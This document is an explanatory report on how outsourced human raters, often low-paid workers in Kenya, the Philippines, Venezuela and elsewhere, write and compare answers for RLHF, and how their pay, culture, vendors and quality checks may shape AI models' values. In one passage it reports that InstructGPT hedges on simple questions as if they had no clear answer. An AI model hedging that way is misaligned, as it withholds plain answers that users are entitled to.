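# How hiring low-cost raters abroad may shape the values of AI models

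## How human ratings are bought and how they enter a model

A large language model writes text by predicting which words are likely to come next. A developer first trains it on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. The result, called a base model, can continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably answer questions, refuse dangerous requests or stay civil. Developers train it to do these things afterwards, in a stage called post-training. For much of that stage they have relied on raters, people who write answers for the model to imitate or judge which of its own answers is better.

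The company that wants the ratings (the buyer) usually orders them from a vendor, a firm that recruits, pays and manages raters. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* explains that demand for labelled data has spread this work to countries where labour is cheaper, such as Kenya, India, the Philippines and Venezuela. People in one country therefore often judge how an assistant should speak to people in another. It is an open question whether the raters' culture, insecure income or haste affects the values that AI models express. The answer depends on how ratings are ordered, collected and used in training.

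### Four kinds of rating work

Press and policy reports tend to use "data labelling" for very different jobs. Some raters outline objects in pictures so that, for example, a self-driving car can tell a pedestrian from a cyclist. Doubtful cases require judgement. *SAM 3* (2025), which presents a model for picking out objects in images, describes weekly meetings between the researchers and their vendor, and a spreadsheet of decisions on such cases. But a bad outline only makes an image model worse at outlining, and doesn't affect a chatbot's manners or morals.

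Other raters flag toxic text. TIME's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, from January 2023, reported that outsourced workers in Kenya labelled examples of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse to train a detector for such language. OpenAI confirmed that they had helped develop a tool that tags problematic content, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI underpaying Kenyan workers who are making platform less toxic* (2023). A detector can block an answer or remove passages from training text, but it does not show the assistant how to answer everything else. The labellers' sense of what is offensive may therefore narrow what users read.

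Raters show a model how to answer through demonstrations and comparisons. A demonstration is a complete answer that a rater writes for the model to imitate. A comparison produces a preference label, which records which of two answers the rater judged better. Evidence about an assistant's values should therefore come, as far as possible, from people who do this work. Findings about image work or toxicity filters apply only where the jobs share workers, vendors or conditions, and outsiders can seldom tell whether they do. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which proposes a way to audit preference labels, notes that public sources typically don't report the overlap between people who label unsafe content and people who rate preferences.

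### One job, from the order to the model

OpenAI documented unusually well the early rating job it used to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes each step, and most later jobs resemble this one in outline. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) gives similar detail on a more recent job, which produced an open dataset of over 40,000 comparisons for the chip maker NVIDIA.

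An invented prompt makes the steps easier to follow. A user writes that his mother wants him to move back to their home town, that he has a good job where he is, and that he does not know how to tell her no. The model produces two answers:

- Answer A: "It would be best to raise the matter with your mother respectfully and in person. Parents make many sacrifices, and you may wish to consider whether a compromise, such as longer visits, would honour her wishes."
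- Answer B: "Just tell her straight. You love her, you've got a good job and you're staying. It's your life, so don't let guilt make the decision for you."

Answer A is formal and emphasizes duty to parents, while Answer B is casual and emphasizes personal independence. Neither is dangerous or contains a factual error.

**The buyer writes instructions.** OpenAI asked raters to look for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and to put helpfulness first when producing training data. For borderline cases in its final evaluations, it suggested that raters consider which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. NVIDIA's longer guidelines define scales for correctness, clarity, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness. NVIDIA also told raters to skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice, which removes some of the prompts where values matter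 most. The question about the mother would not be skipped, but neither set of published guidelines settles how much a grown son owes her, so the rater has to decide that or guess what the buyer would want.

**The vendor recruits and pays.** OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the vendor Scale AI. It screened them first, partly by how often they agreed with its own researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, with a soft cut-off at 75% agreement. For the NVIDIA job, Scale AI and a second vendor, Translated, found and managed more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. The vendor largely decides pay. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), on an earlier NVIDIA dataset, explains that Scale AI sets it by project, skill and regional cost of living, among other things. Buyers differ in how much contact they have with raters.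 OpenAI's researchers answered raters' questions in a shared chat room, whereas the team that built *InterMT* (2025), a dataset of conversations that mix text and images, sent guidelines to its vendor and never dealt with the raters. Some raters do not know who the buyer is.

**Raters write demonstrations, and the model imitates them.** OpenAI collected demonstrations for 12,725 training prompts, 11,295 of which raters had written themselves. Supervised fine-tuning makes the model more likely to reply to each prompt with the rater's words. If a rater writes a reply to the son, the rater's vocabulary, politeness and view of family all go into the training data.

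**Raters compare answers.** For another 33,000 or so prompts, OpenAI showed raters between four and nine answers and asked them to rank these from best to worst. To save money, it had most sets of answers ranked by one rater each. Wang and colleagues asked three to five people to judge each pair of answers on a scale that ran from "much better" to "slightly better" in each direction, and to justify the choice in a sentence or two. The justification is useful because the label is the same whether a rater likes an answer's courtesy, agrees with its view of mothers, or finds it safer to defend to a supervisor.

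**A reward model learns to predict the raters' choices.** This second model reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Training adjusts the scores so that the gap between two answers matches the odds that a rater would prefer one to the other. Equal scores mean each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. With the formula OpenAI used, a one-point gap means the higher-scoring answer has about a 73% chance. If raters repeatedly chose answers like A, the reward model may come to score formal, dutiful answers higher in general, including on prompts that no rater saw. A modest number of labels can therefore affect the scores of many other answers.

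**The assistant trains against the reward model.** It receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty discourages it from drifting too far from the version that learned from demonstrations. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts for this step, without any human labels. The procedure from comparisons onward is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known form of preference learning. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train directly on the preference labels, but they depend on raters just as much.

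After training, the son who asks about his mother gets an answer closer to Answer A. The change can be large. Raters preferred the answers of the biggest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

### Four explanations for the same answer

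Suppose a tester finds that a released assistant really does lean towards formality and filial duty. At least four accounts would fit.

The raters' own culture may have influenced their choices. Perhaps more of them grew up where a son's duty to his mother outweighs his career, or learned an English in which Answer B sounds rude. Ouyang and colleagues write that some labelling tasks rest on value judgements that contractors' beliefs, cultural backgrounds and personal histories may affect. If culture explains the choices, raters from different countries should choose differently even with the same instructions, time and pay relative to local prices.

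Raters' working conditions may affect their ratings. Privacy International describes raters in Venezuela and Colombia who worked against strict timers and lost a task to other workers if they ran out of time. Under that pressure, and without a secure income, a rater might favour whichever answer looks careful at a glance. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* argues that collecting many labels does not correct this, since raters who share vendors, schedules and tools may all lean the same way. If the bias comes from the job, a rater in Ohio on the same terms should show it too, and a rater in Nairobi with more time and a steady contract should show less of it.

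The choice of vendor can also affect the ratings. In the NVIDIA data, Scale AI's raters tended to give strong verdicts, while Translated's raters more often called one answer only slightly better. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI may train its raters, explicitly or not, to judge more strongly. They also say that Translated's prompts, which were not in English, may have been easier, which would have made the answers differ less.

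One possible explanation is that the values come from the buyer's instructions and the raters only pass them on. Ouyang and colleagues say that their model follows their own preferences as researchers, because they wrote the instructions and settled the doubtful cases. The philosopher Steve Coyne would call this extension: raters extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. But in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), Coyne also points to a 2022 Anthropic project whose designers mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement. So this explanation may be mostly right for one project and mostly wrong for another. Coyne adds that raters who receive a vague instruction cannot tell whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own sense of harm. If the instructions determine the values,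 changing the guidelines should change the labels a lot, while hiring raters in a different country should hardly change them.

Human ratings can strongly affect a model's answers even though they make up a small part of its training data. The base model has already learned from a vast amount of writing on subjects such as mothers and sons. But in InstructGPT, reinforcement learning changed the answers drastically while using 60 units of computing, on OpenAI's measure, compared with 3,640 for training GPT-3. Developers increasingly also have one model rate another's answers, and Coyne reports initial studies in which this worked about as well as human rating on benchmarks, or better, at much lower cost. This does not necessarily remove the influence of human raters, since the AI rater may have learned its preferences from earlier human labels.

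The four accounts can all be partly true, and the first two are hard to separate. When buyers send work to a low-wage country, the raters' culture and working conditions both change, and often the vendor does too. A simple comparison of Kenyan and American labels would mix the effects of all three.

### The links that must hold

Five conditions must hold in sequence for raters' location to shape an assistant's values. If one fails, the effect stops there.

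| Link | What has to be true | What tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Price helps to decide where buyers and vendors hire people to write and compare answers | Contracts, pay scales, company disclosures, press investigations |
| Pool | The resulting raters differ, in culture or working conditions, from those the buyer would otherwise have hired | Surveys of raters, interviews, fieldwork |
| Labels | The difference tilts demonstrations or preference labels in one direction, and the tilt gets past quality checks | Experiments in which different raters, or the same raters on different terms, judge the same answers |
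| Training | The model picks up the tilt from the labels | Training experiments that start from one base model and vary the labels |
| Behaviour | The tilt survives all later training and shows in the product | Tests of released models' wording and opinions |

Quality checks at the third link can strengthen or weaken the raters' shared lean. Wang and colleagues kept only the three judgements that agreed best on each pair, and discarded the pair if those three differed by more than two points. Such a filter catches careless raters, but if four raters out of five prefer the dutiful answer, it can also remove the fifth rater's judgement and so strengthen the pool's lean in the data. Gold labels, which are answers that the buyer or vendor sets in advance to check raters, pull raters towards the judgement of whoever set them.

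Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and measured how well these predicted the fifth group's choices. Accuracy was 69.6%, against 72.4% for raters whose labels were used in training, so the reward models had learned more than the quirks of particular people. But all five groups came through the same vendors and screening and worked from the same instructions, so the test would not have detected a bias they all shared.

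Tests of released models have the opposite weakness. They examine the assistants people actually use and can show that an assistant prefers Answer A, but not why. The preference might come from a rater in Manila, a sentence in OpenAI's guidelines or a few million web pages about family life. Philosophical argument tests none of the five links, but addresses the separate question of whether a buyer who chose raters by price, without asking what else they would bring to the work, still made a choice about values.

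## Where raters are hired, what they are paid and why

Price can affect an assistant's values through its raters' location only if it helps decide where buyers and vendors hire the people who write and compare answers. Few records of these decisions exist. Developers publish little about their raters, and journalists have mostly investigated people who outline images or flag toxic text. One of the fullest accounts of raters who taught a chatbot how to answer is still an appendix to the 2022 InstructGPT paper.

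### InstructGPT's raters

Ouyang and colleagues sent an anonymous survey to their roughly 40 contractors, and 19 replied. The reported nationalities fit 18 answers: four Filipinos (22%), four Bangladeshis (22%), three Americans (17%) and one person (5%) each from Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. These figures leave out more than half of the contractors, and they don't show where people lived, since a Filipino contractor may live in California. The researchers describe the raters as mostly English-speaking people living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Bangladesh is in South Asia, so this description either omits a large group or uses "Southeast Asia" loosely. Still, only four of the 18 were American or Canadian, so people from low-wage countries very probably wrote and compared a good part of the answers.

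OpenAI does not seem to have picked these nationalities. Ouyang and colleagues explain that for legal reasons they could not hire by demographic criteria, so they gave candidates a test and chose from the anonymized results. Candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked answers, scoring higher the more often they agreed with the researchers. They also wrote replies to sensitive prompts, which the researchers marked out of seven, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize offensive speech. The mix of countries therefore depended first on which candidates Upwork and Scale AI could supply.

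The test probably brought the group's judgments closer to those of OpenAI's staff than a random draw from the same vendors would have been. A candidate in Manila, for example, had to rank answers much as the researchers did to pass. This weakens the case for a strong cultural tilt in this dataset, although a cut-off of about 75% agreement could easily allow one. The raters who passed also do not seem to have been especially uniform in their judgments. They agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for raters OpenAI hired from the same vendors without testing.

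According to Ouyang and colleagues, their model follows their own preferences, those of the raters and those of OpenAI's customers. The raters' choices depended on the instructions, on who gave them and on the fact that this was a paid job. The customers supplied most of the prompts for the later training steps, and most had come off a waiting list that began with OpenAI's own employees. The researchers don't claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences. The model hedges too much, answering simple questions as if they had no clear answer, and they suspect this is partly because they told raters to reward epistemic humility.

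The paper gives no hourly rate. In a satisfaction survey, 17 of the 19 respondents agreed that the pay was fair and two were neutral.

The survey also counts each rater once, but a few raters can produce most of the labels a model learns from. *WebGPT* (2021) describes another OpenAI project from the period, which trained a model to answer questions using a web browser. OpenAI hired 10 people through Upwork and 46 through a vendor called Surge AI, most of them graduates, and paid them by the hour instead of by the task. Five of the 56 produced about half the data. If the work on InstructGPT was divided as unevenly, the nationalities of the two or three raters who did the most could matter more than the survey's overall results. *WebGPT* doesn't give the raters' countries in its account of the hiring.

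Some raters are hired in the United States, including staff at GlobalLogic, a subcontractor, who helped to train Google's Gemini models. *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, an investigation by Rojas for the news agency AFP in October 2025, reported that almost 250 people had lost their jobs there the month before, after several had complained about pay discrepancies and called for better conditions. One of them, a 31-year-old from Boston, had been campaigning for sick leave and affordable health care. These raters live in the same country as many of Gemini's users, but have some of the same job insecurity as raters in Nairobi. Any bias that comes from fear of losing the job could therefore persist even if companies hired only American raters.

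### The Sama contracts

In the best-known purchase of cheap labelling, OpenAI signed three contracts in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total, with Sama, a San Francisco firm that employs people in Kenya, Uganda and India. Around three dozen workers in Kenya labelled text for OpenAI's toxicity detector. They did not compare an assistant's answers, so the contracts are not evidence that Kenyan preferences entered ChatGPT. The contracts do provide an unusually clear record of who set the price and who set the wage.

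A TIME reporter read the contracts and the workers' payslips and found that OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. The most junior labellers, who made up most of the teams, took home at least $1.32 an hour after tax, or up to $1.44 if they beat all their targets. Senior labellers who checked their work could earn up to $2. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi at the time was $1.52. A Sama spokesperson disputed the figures, saying that workers earned between $1.46 and $3.74 after tax and that the $12.50 also covered infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders. Even at $3.74, a labeller received less than a third of what OpenAI paid.

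OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for managing pay and mental health provision, and that OpenAI had set no productivity targets. In 2025, Google's spokesman similarly told AFP that Google's subcontractor GlobalLogic was responsible for working conditions because it was the employer. A company that buys labels this way knows the hourly rate it is billed, but may know very little about the raters, including whether they are tired, frightened or about to quit.

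Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early, after a pilot project in which it collected violent and sexual images, some of them illegal in the United States. Employees told TIME that their managers gave another reason, the bad publicity over Sama's moderation work for Facebook. Most of the labellers moved to lower-paid projects and others lost their jobs. In January 2023, Sama announced that it would leave text work and content moderation to concentrate on labelling images and video.

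### Remotasks, country by country

Scale AI, one of the two firms that supplied InstructGPT's raters, launched Remotasks in 2017 to recruit freelancers around the world, who sign up online and earn money by the task. Reporters have followed the movements of Remotasks more closely than those of any other platform. Ouyang and colleagues name Scale AI but not Remotasks, so it is unclear whether any of their raters came through Remotasks.

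Scale AI first recruited workers in the Philippines and Kenya. MIT Technology Review's *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022) describes both as natural choices because they had a long history of outsourced work for foreign companies, many good English speakers and low wages. Competing platforms noticed a surge of sign-ups from Venezuela, whose economy was collapsing. By mid-2018 about 200,000 Venezuelans had registered with two of them, Hive Micro and Spare5, and made up 75% of their workforces, according to research by Florian Alexander Schmidt, a professor in Dresden. The 200,000 figure counts registrations, so the number of active workers was presumably smaller. A 2025 Rest of World article, *Venezuelan migrants relied on clickwork to survive. Now AI is replacing them*, also gives a share of up to 75% for Scale AI, though Scale only started to recruit heavily in Venezuela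 in 2019.

Scale went there for its most labour-intensive work, labelling lidar, the laser scans that self-driving cars use to measure their surroundings. It recruited through referral codes and social media, and in 2020 it opened a programme called Remotasks Plus, which promised minimum hourly wages and bonuses. Early in 2021 it cut the bonuses, and that April it closed the programme. Some workers said they never received their last payment. Scale's head of operations said its records showed no outstanding payments.

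In the Philippines, pay fell at about the same time. *Behind the AI boom, an army of overseas workers in 'digital sweatshops'* (The Washington Post, 2023) reports that workers there said they could at first earn as much as $200 a week. A former employee of Scale's local affiliate said the rate on some projects fell in 2021 from $10 a task to less than one cent. The workers connected the fall with the platform's expansion into India and Venezuela, and the owner of an outsourcing firm that had worked with the affiliate described a "race to the bottom" as Remotasks auctioned work globally. Competition from lower-wage countries is a plausible cause, but the timing doesn't fit exactly, since Scale had been recruiting Venezuelans for two years by then. The pandemic had also sent large numbers of new workers to the platforms while clients were cutting their budgets, and MIT Technology Review's reporters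 found that this oversupply lowered the price of labelling generally. Under either explanation, Filipino workers' pay depended on how many people elsewhere would do the same tasks for less.

By early 2022 Scale was expanding in Kenya, buying advertisements aimed at Kenyans and running training camps in Nairobi. It left in March 2024. Wanga (2024), in *Popular online gig site Remotasks ceases Kenyan operations*, published the email that users received. It said the company was ending operations "in your current location" from March 8 and gave no specific reason. Jon Gold, a technology reporter relaying a Rest of World investigation that month, wrote that workers in Nigeria and Pakistan had also lost access. Okinyi (2024), a former Remotasks worker in Nairobi, reports in the interview collection *Impact of Remotasks' Closure on Kenyan Workers* that thousands of accounts were closed across African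 countries.

The company's later explanation doesn't sit well with that email. It told Rojas in 2025 that it had reduced its presence in Kenya, but had closed accounts because their owners broke its rules. Rule-breaking by individuals would not require it to leave a whole country. CBS News noted that the shutdown came as workers were starting to complain in public about unpaid work, while the company maintained that it had paid for everything done within its guidelines. Whatever the reason was, wages alone can't explain the exit, because Kenyan labour was no more expensive in March than it had been in February. Low pay helps to explain why a vendor enters a country, and less often why it leaves. (The sudden change of pool has also been useful to researchers who look for raters' English in released models.)

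Most of this work was labelling image and sensor data rather than teaching an assistant how to speak. Venezuelans mainly labelled images and lidar, and most of the 25 annotators in India interviewed for *Whose AI Dream?* (2022) specialized in pictures and video for the car industry. Remotasks also carried some language work. The Washington Post reported that Filipino freelancers edited passages of text for language models, and Musau (2024), in *Remotasks users unable to access popular online gig site*, lists copywriting and AI model training among the tasks that Kenyans lost. Nobody outside Scale knows how much of that writing was used as demonstrations for a chatbot.

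Other companies still hire labellers in Kenya. The Decoder's *Chinese AI firms build shadow workforce in Kenya*, which summarizes a 2025 report by Rest of World, describes companies that recruit students and graduates over WhatsApp, without contracts, to label large amounts of video. They pay as little as 700 shillings, or $5.42, for a shift that can last 12 hours. At that rate, a 12-hour shift pays about 45 cents an hour, a third of what Sama's most junior labellers took home nearly four years earlier.

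### What raters earn

Published pay figures come from different years, jobs and sources, and no two describe quite the same work.

| Place and date | Work | Pay | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, 2021–22 | Flagging toxic text for OpenAI, through Sama | $1.32–$2 an hour after tax ($1.46–$3.74 according to Sama) | Payslips, contracts and interviews (TIME) |
| Venezuela, 2022 | Remotasks, largely images and lidar | A little over 90 cents an hour on average | Statement by a Scale AI executive (MIT Technology Review) |
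| Philippines, 2023 | Remotasks, images and some text | Often far below the minimum wage of $6–$10 a day | Interviews with 36 workers (The Washington Post) |
| Kenya, 2025 | Video for Chinese companies | As little as $5.42 for a shift of up to 12 hours | Press report (The Decoder) |
| Outlier, a Scale AI platform for specialists, 2025 | Expert work in fields such as biology, coding or Malay | $30–$50 an hour | Advertised rates (Rojas) |

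The Venezuelan average comes from the vendor and may overstate what raters earn. When MIT Technology Review's reporter in Venezuela opened an account, she earned 11 cents for two hours of work, including a tutorial and 20 tasks at a penny each. Beginners are slow, so her result may be as unrepresentative as the vendor's average.

The best way to isolate the effect of location on pay would be to compare rates for the same task on the same platform in two countries. Workers in Venezuela and North Africa believed that Remotasks treated them worse than Filipinos and Europeans. Scale's head of operations denied this in 2022 and said that pay depended on the project, not on geography. Two years later, NVIDIA's researchers wrote that Scale sets rates partly by regional cost of living. Both statements could be accurate if Scale had changed its policy or if it offered different projects in different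 countries. The chief technology officer of Appen, an older platform that worked for Google and Facebook, said that the company adjusts the pay for each task to the minimum wage where the worker lives.

A wage that is low in dollars is not always low locally. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan engineer who moved to Colombia in 2019, told MIT Technology Review that Appen initially paid her about what she had earned in a call centre. Working from home also let her manage her diabetes. Later the supply of tasks became erratic, and she might make $6 one week and then $300 in a few hours. Her hourly pay may have been acceptable on average, but her income was quite insecure. This matters for the explanation that working conditions bias labels, because a rater who needs the next task may rate differently from one who is only low-paid. Buyers can learn almost nothing from dollar rates by country about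 which kind of rater they have hired.

### Why these countries

English probably determines which countries can supply chatbot ratings and which can supply only picture labels. Fuentes translated her task instructions with Google Translate, which is good enough for deciding whether an object is jewellery or a handbag, but hardly for writing a model answer in natural English or judging which of two replies to an anxious son sounds kinder. Among countries with enough English speakers, wages then help determine where companies hire. This fits the little that developers have published, since Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the two largest nationalities in the InstructGPT survey and no Venezuelan appeared in it.

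Low wages alone do not explain where raters are hired. Schmidt told MIT Technology Review that Venezuela combined "poverty and good infrastructure". It had many well-educated people with internet access, some of whom used laptops that an earlier government programme had given to schoolchildren. When the currency became nearly worthless around 2018, a few dollars a day from an American platform was worth more than many professional salaries. In Kenya, unemployment pushes people towards this work. The Decoder's report put the rate among young people at 67% in July 2025. Kenya also has no law on data annotation, so the platforms' own terms govern the work.

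Time zones probably affect raters more than they affect the choice of country. Fuentes found that clients tend to post tasks during their own working hours. For an American client, that is daytime in Colombia but evening and night in Nairobi, so a Kenyan may be competing for these tasks after another job. One woman MIT Technology Review spoke to worked full time for a data-labelling firm with a good reputation, then logged on to Remotasks at 3 a.m.

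Most of these reasons come from researchers, journalists and workers. Buyers rarely explain why their raters live where they do. OpenAI said it kept its team of InstructGPT raters small so that researchers could communicate closely with people who did the work full time, and that it had most comparisons labelled only once to save money. Neither reason concerns where the raters lived. On this evidence, the vendor generally decides where to recruit, under pressure to keep its price down, and the buyer gets the raters the vendor recruits.

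Anthropic is a partial exception, since it told AFP that its subcontractors must pay raters at least $16 an hour. That is more than the hourly price OpenAI paid Sama in 2021, which also covered Sama's overheads. If vendors comply, this minimum removes much of the saving from hiring in Kenya or the Philippines, although they can still recruit there.

### The move to experts and AI raters

Developers of the earliest chatbots needed raters who could write clearly and follow instructions. As models improved, laypeople found it harder to tell whether an answer in chemistry or mathematics was right, and developers began to look for specialists. By 2025 Scale AI's Outlier platform advertised $30 to $50 an hour to specialists, while AFP reported that Remotasks, another Scale platform, paid about one cent for tasks that could take hours. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, who has interviewed such workers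 from 30 countries, found that most still lived in low-wage countries, although the industry was growing in the United States and Europe. Scale had also been seeking more contractors in the United States for military data, which is sensitive enough that workers' location itself matters.

Advertised pay has since risen much further. On December 5, 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* listed 4,968 openings, with a median advertised rate of $50 an hour. Only 18% were open to applicants worldwide. The site is a commercial job board that also recruits experts for AI companies, so it has an interest in making the field look lucrative. Its figures are advertised rates, and workers who get tasks irregularly may earn far less. The median also excludes platforms that pay pennies per task and list no hourly rate.

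Country is only one source of the differences in advertised pay. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares platforms that advertise the same kind of work. Among jobs open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically offered 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one. Across jobs in all countries the typical gap was slightly smaller, at 3.8 times, although the two comparisons do not cover exactly the same kinds of work. For law, medicine and finance, Surge AI's median was $300 an hour and Welo Data's was $12, partly because the two recruit in different countries. But Volga Partners offered people in the United States only $24 for such jobs. A buyer's choice of vendor may therefore change the kind of person who does the rating as much as moving the work to another continent would.

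Low-wage raters may still matter for what assistants value, although some value-laden work has become expensive. Jobs in "red-teaming and AI safety", which include trying to provoke a model into bad behaviour, had a median of $90 an hour among roles open to Americans. But most expert hiring is for subjects with right answers, and a doctor who corrects an assistant's account of drug doses is not telling it how to talk to a grieving widow. The advertisements don't show who now judges tone, tact and family advice, or how many such judgements developers still buy.

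Some of those judgements come from AI models. AI raters are much cheaper than human ones, so they compete first with people whose main advantage was price. The Rest of World article on Venezuelan migrants describes this in simple labelling. Fuentes, by then ten years into her work for Appen, was competing with thousands of others for tasks that paid 5 to 25 cents. She might have to name the genre of a film or say whether an image was AI-generated. Her experience involves small labelling tasks, so it can't establish how far developers have replaced human preference labels.

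Workers in low-wage countries still do other kinds of work, some of it more relevant to how a chatbot talks than lidar labelling is. In March 2026, 404 Media's *AI Is African Intelligence* described Kenyan labellers who train, refine and moderate AI products and often earn a few dollars a day. One of them, Michael Geoffrey Asia, had worked as the human behind AI sex bots. Whoever writes such conversations has to decide what affection and politeness sound like. *How Big Tech hides its outsourced African workforce*, by Wangari and Vaidyanathan, reports on a map of such workers in 39 African countries, who are employed through firms in the United States, Europe and Asia.

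Market forecasts give little idea of the size of this trade. The consultancy Grand View Research valued the data labelling market at $3.8 billion in 2024 and expects it to exceed $17 billion within five years. But it sells such forecasts to the industry, and its total covers pictures, sound and text, with no separate figure for the people who compare a chatbot's answers.

### Rented accounts and missing records

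Even a vendor's own list of raters by country would be unreliable. *Scams and Shadow Workers*, published by AlgorithmWatch, describes a black market in which the owner of an American or European account hires someone else, usually in a poorer country, to do the rating, and the two split the wage. Sellers advertise on Facebook and run WhatsApp groups, one of which uses a version of Remotasks' name, apparently without any official connection. Other workers use a VPN, software that makes a computer appear to be somewhere else. Appen's spokesperson said in 2022 that the company had seen more people do this to get higher wages, and that it closed their accounts. In some Venezuelan families, parents and children took turns on a single computer.

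Errors in raters' recorded locations tend to overstate how many ratings come from rich countries, because people have a strong reason to pass for Americans and almost none to pass for Kenyans. Comparisons by recorded country will also understate the differences between countries, since some of the "American" labels come from Nairobi. Where the account's owner takes a cut, a rater using an account paid $40 may earn $20, so researchers cannot rely on the official rate to study pay.

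Developers add to the uncertainty by disclosing little about their contractors. TIME reported that OpenAI does not disclose which outsourcing firms it uses, and Meta and Microsoft declined to discuss their dealings with Scale AI when AFP asked. Contracts often forbid vendors to speak, and non-disclosure agreements bind many of the workers. Fuentes said an employer owed her about $900, but she could not name it. Wangari and Vaidyanathan found that some intermediaries did not fully comply even with legal requests for data about their workers.

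Academic papers also have gaps in what they report about raters. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) assesses how language-technology papers from 2018 to 2025 describe the people who labelled their data, checking pay, nationality and country of residence separately. It counts nationality as reported only where a paper gives actual numbers. By that standard, the InstructGPT paper reports nationality, based on 19 replies, but it does not report pay. To trace how pay affects a model's values, an outsider would need both nationality and pay, along with the number of labels each rater produced and some assurance that the account's owner did the work.

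## What happens at work: interviews and fieldwork with raters

Researchers have learned how raters choose their answers mostly by interviewing them, since contracts and payslips show only who did the rating and for how much. Many of those interviewed tried to work out what the client wanted and answered that way regardless of their own views. If people who compare a chatbot's answers do the same, low-cost raters pass on the client's values more than their own. But nearly all the fieldwork covers people who labelled pictures or flagged content, so it is only indirect evidence about chatbot raters.

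### Whom the researchers interviewed

Most of the evidence comes from four studies. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) watched people label images at two companies, in Buenos Aires and Sofia. For *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) added three platforms that operate in Venezuela and collected 210 instruction documents. (The philosopher Michel Foucault used "dispositif" to mean a network of rules, habits and objects that shapes what people do.) For *Whose AI Dream?*, three Google researchers interviewed people in India's labelling industry by video. For *The poverty of ethical AI*, Muldoon, Cant and colleagues (2023) visited Sama, the firm that once labelled toxic text for OpenAI. The visit was for Fairwork, a research project that scores employers on working conditions.

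| Study | Interviews | Where and when | How the researchers reached people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miceli and colleagues | 24, with annotators, managers and engineers | Buenos Aires, June 2019; Sofia, July 2019; also a Berlin buyer and managers in Iraq, Kenya and India | With the companies' permission |
| Miceli and Posada | 55: 41 workers, 6 managers, 8 people who order labels | Buenos Aires, and Venezuela online, 2019–2021 | Company permission; workers' groups on Facebook and Discord, then referrals |
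| *Whose AI Dream?* | 47: 25 annotators, 10 managers, 12 engineers | Annotators in India, the rest in several countries, December 2020 to July 2021 | Recruitment agencies |
| Muldoon and colleagues | 46 workers and managers, plus an outside sample | Two sites in Nairobi, one in Gulu, Uganda, April and May 2023 | Sama arranged most; the researchers found the outside sample themselves |

The first two studies almost certainly cover the same company, so their findings about it count as one observation. Both describe a Buenos Aires firm that recruited from slums and paid $1.70 an hour, and workers with the same code names, such as Elisabeth and Nati, appear in both.

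Raters have also studied their own workplaces. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, 19 workers in Venezuela, Kenya, Syria, Brazil, France and Germany chose their own questions, did research with their colleagues, and published essays, films and comics. In Kenya, ten workers formed a collective at the end of 2023. WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers* reports that they wanted a trade union but found it difficult to set up, so they founded the Data Labelers Association in early 2025. Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association* reported 339 members in the first week, and The Gig Work Podcast later put the number above 800. The association's leaders have years of experience in the job and are also campaigning for better terms.

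### From the instructions to the label

Buyers begin to shape a label before the rater sees the item. Their instructions list the permitted labels, define them and give examples. The software then shows these labels as a menu, and on the three Venezuelan platforms raters could neither add a label nor suggest a change. In one task, raters had to sort faces into White, African American, Latinx or Hispanic, Asian, Indian and Ambiguous. These US categories made little sense to many of the Latin Americans Miceli and Posada interviewed, but they still had to pick one. Most also had limited English and read the instructions through Google Translate.

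Workers then go through training. One platform, which the researchers call Tasksource, ran unpaid week-long "boot camps". A worker named Cecilia recalled the advice "to think like a machine and not like a human". The Buenos Aires company held meetings to ensure that everyone on a team interpreted the instructions the same way.

The platforms then check raters as they work. Miceli and Posada found the same three methods on all three platforms. The software shows a rater the same item again later and treats a different answer as spam. It mixes in items with a fixed answer (gold labels) and counts a mismatch as an error. It also compares raters' answers to the same item and takes the most common one as correct. This last method is the least certain, because the researchers inferred it from workers' accounts and earlier observations of Amazon Mechanical Turk, an American platform.

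Repeated items test whether raters agree with themselves, gold labels test whether they agree with the buyer, and comparisons with other raters test whether they agree with the pool. But raters on Tasksource and Workerhub, another of the three platforms, see an accuracy score at the top of the screen, and when it falls, they can't tell from it whose view to move towards.

Where companies employ raters in offices, people do much of the checking. In India, a quality analyst typically checked every label from four or five annotators and sent errors back for correction the next morning. Corrections did not count towards the daily target, which for one annotator rose in steps from 30 images to 65. A senior analyst or team leader then checked a random sample, and a project manager checked the work again before delivery. By then, accuracy was usually around 98%, and some companies demanded zero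 errors. Buyers may add their own checks. An engineer at one buyer told the Google researchers that the team hid tests among ordinary tasks to find struggling annotators.

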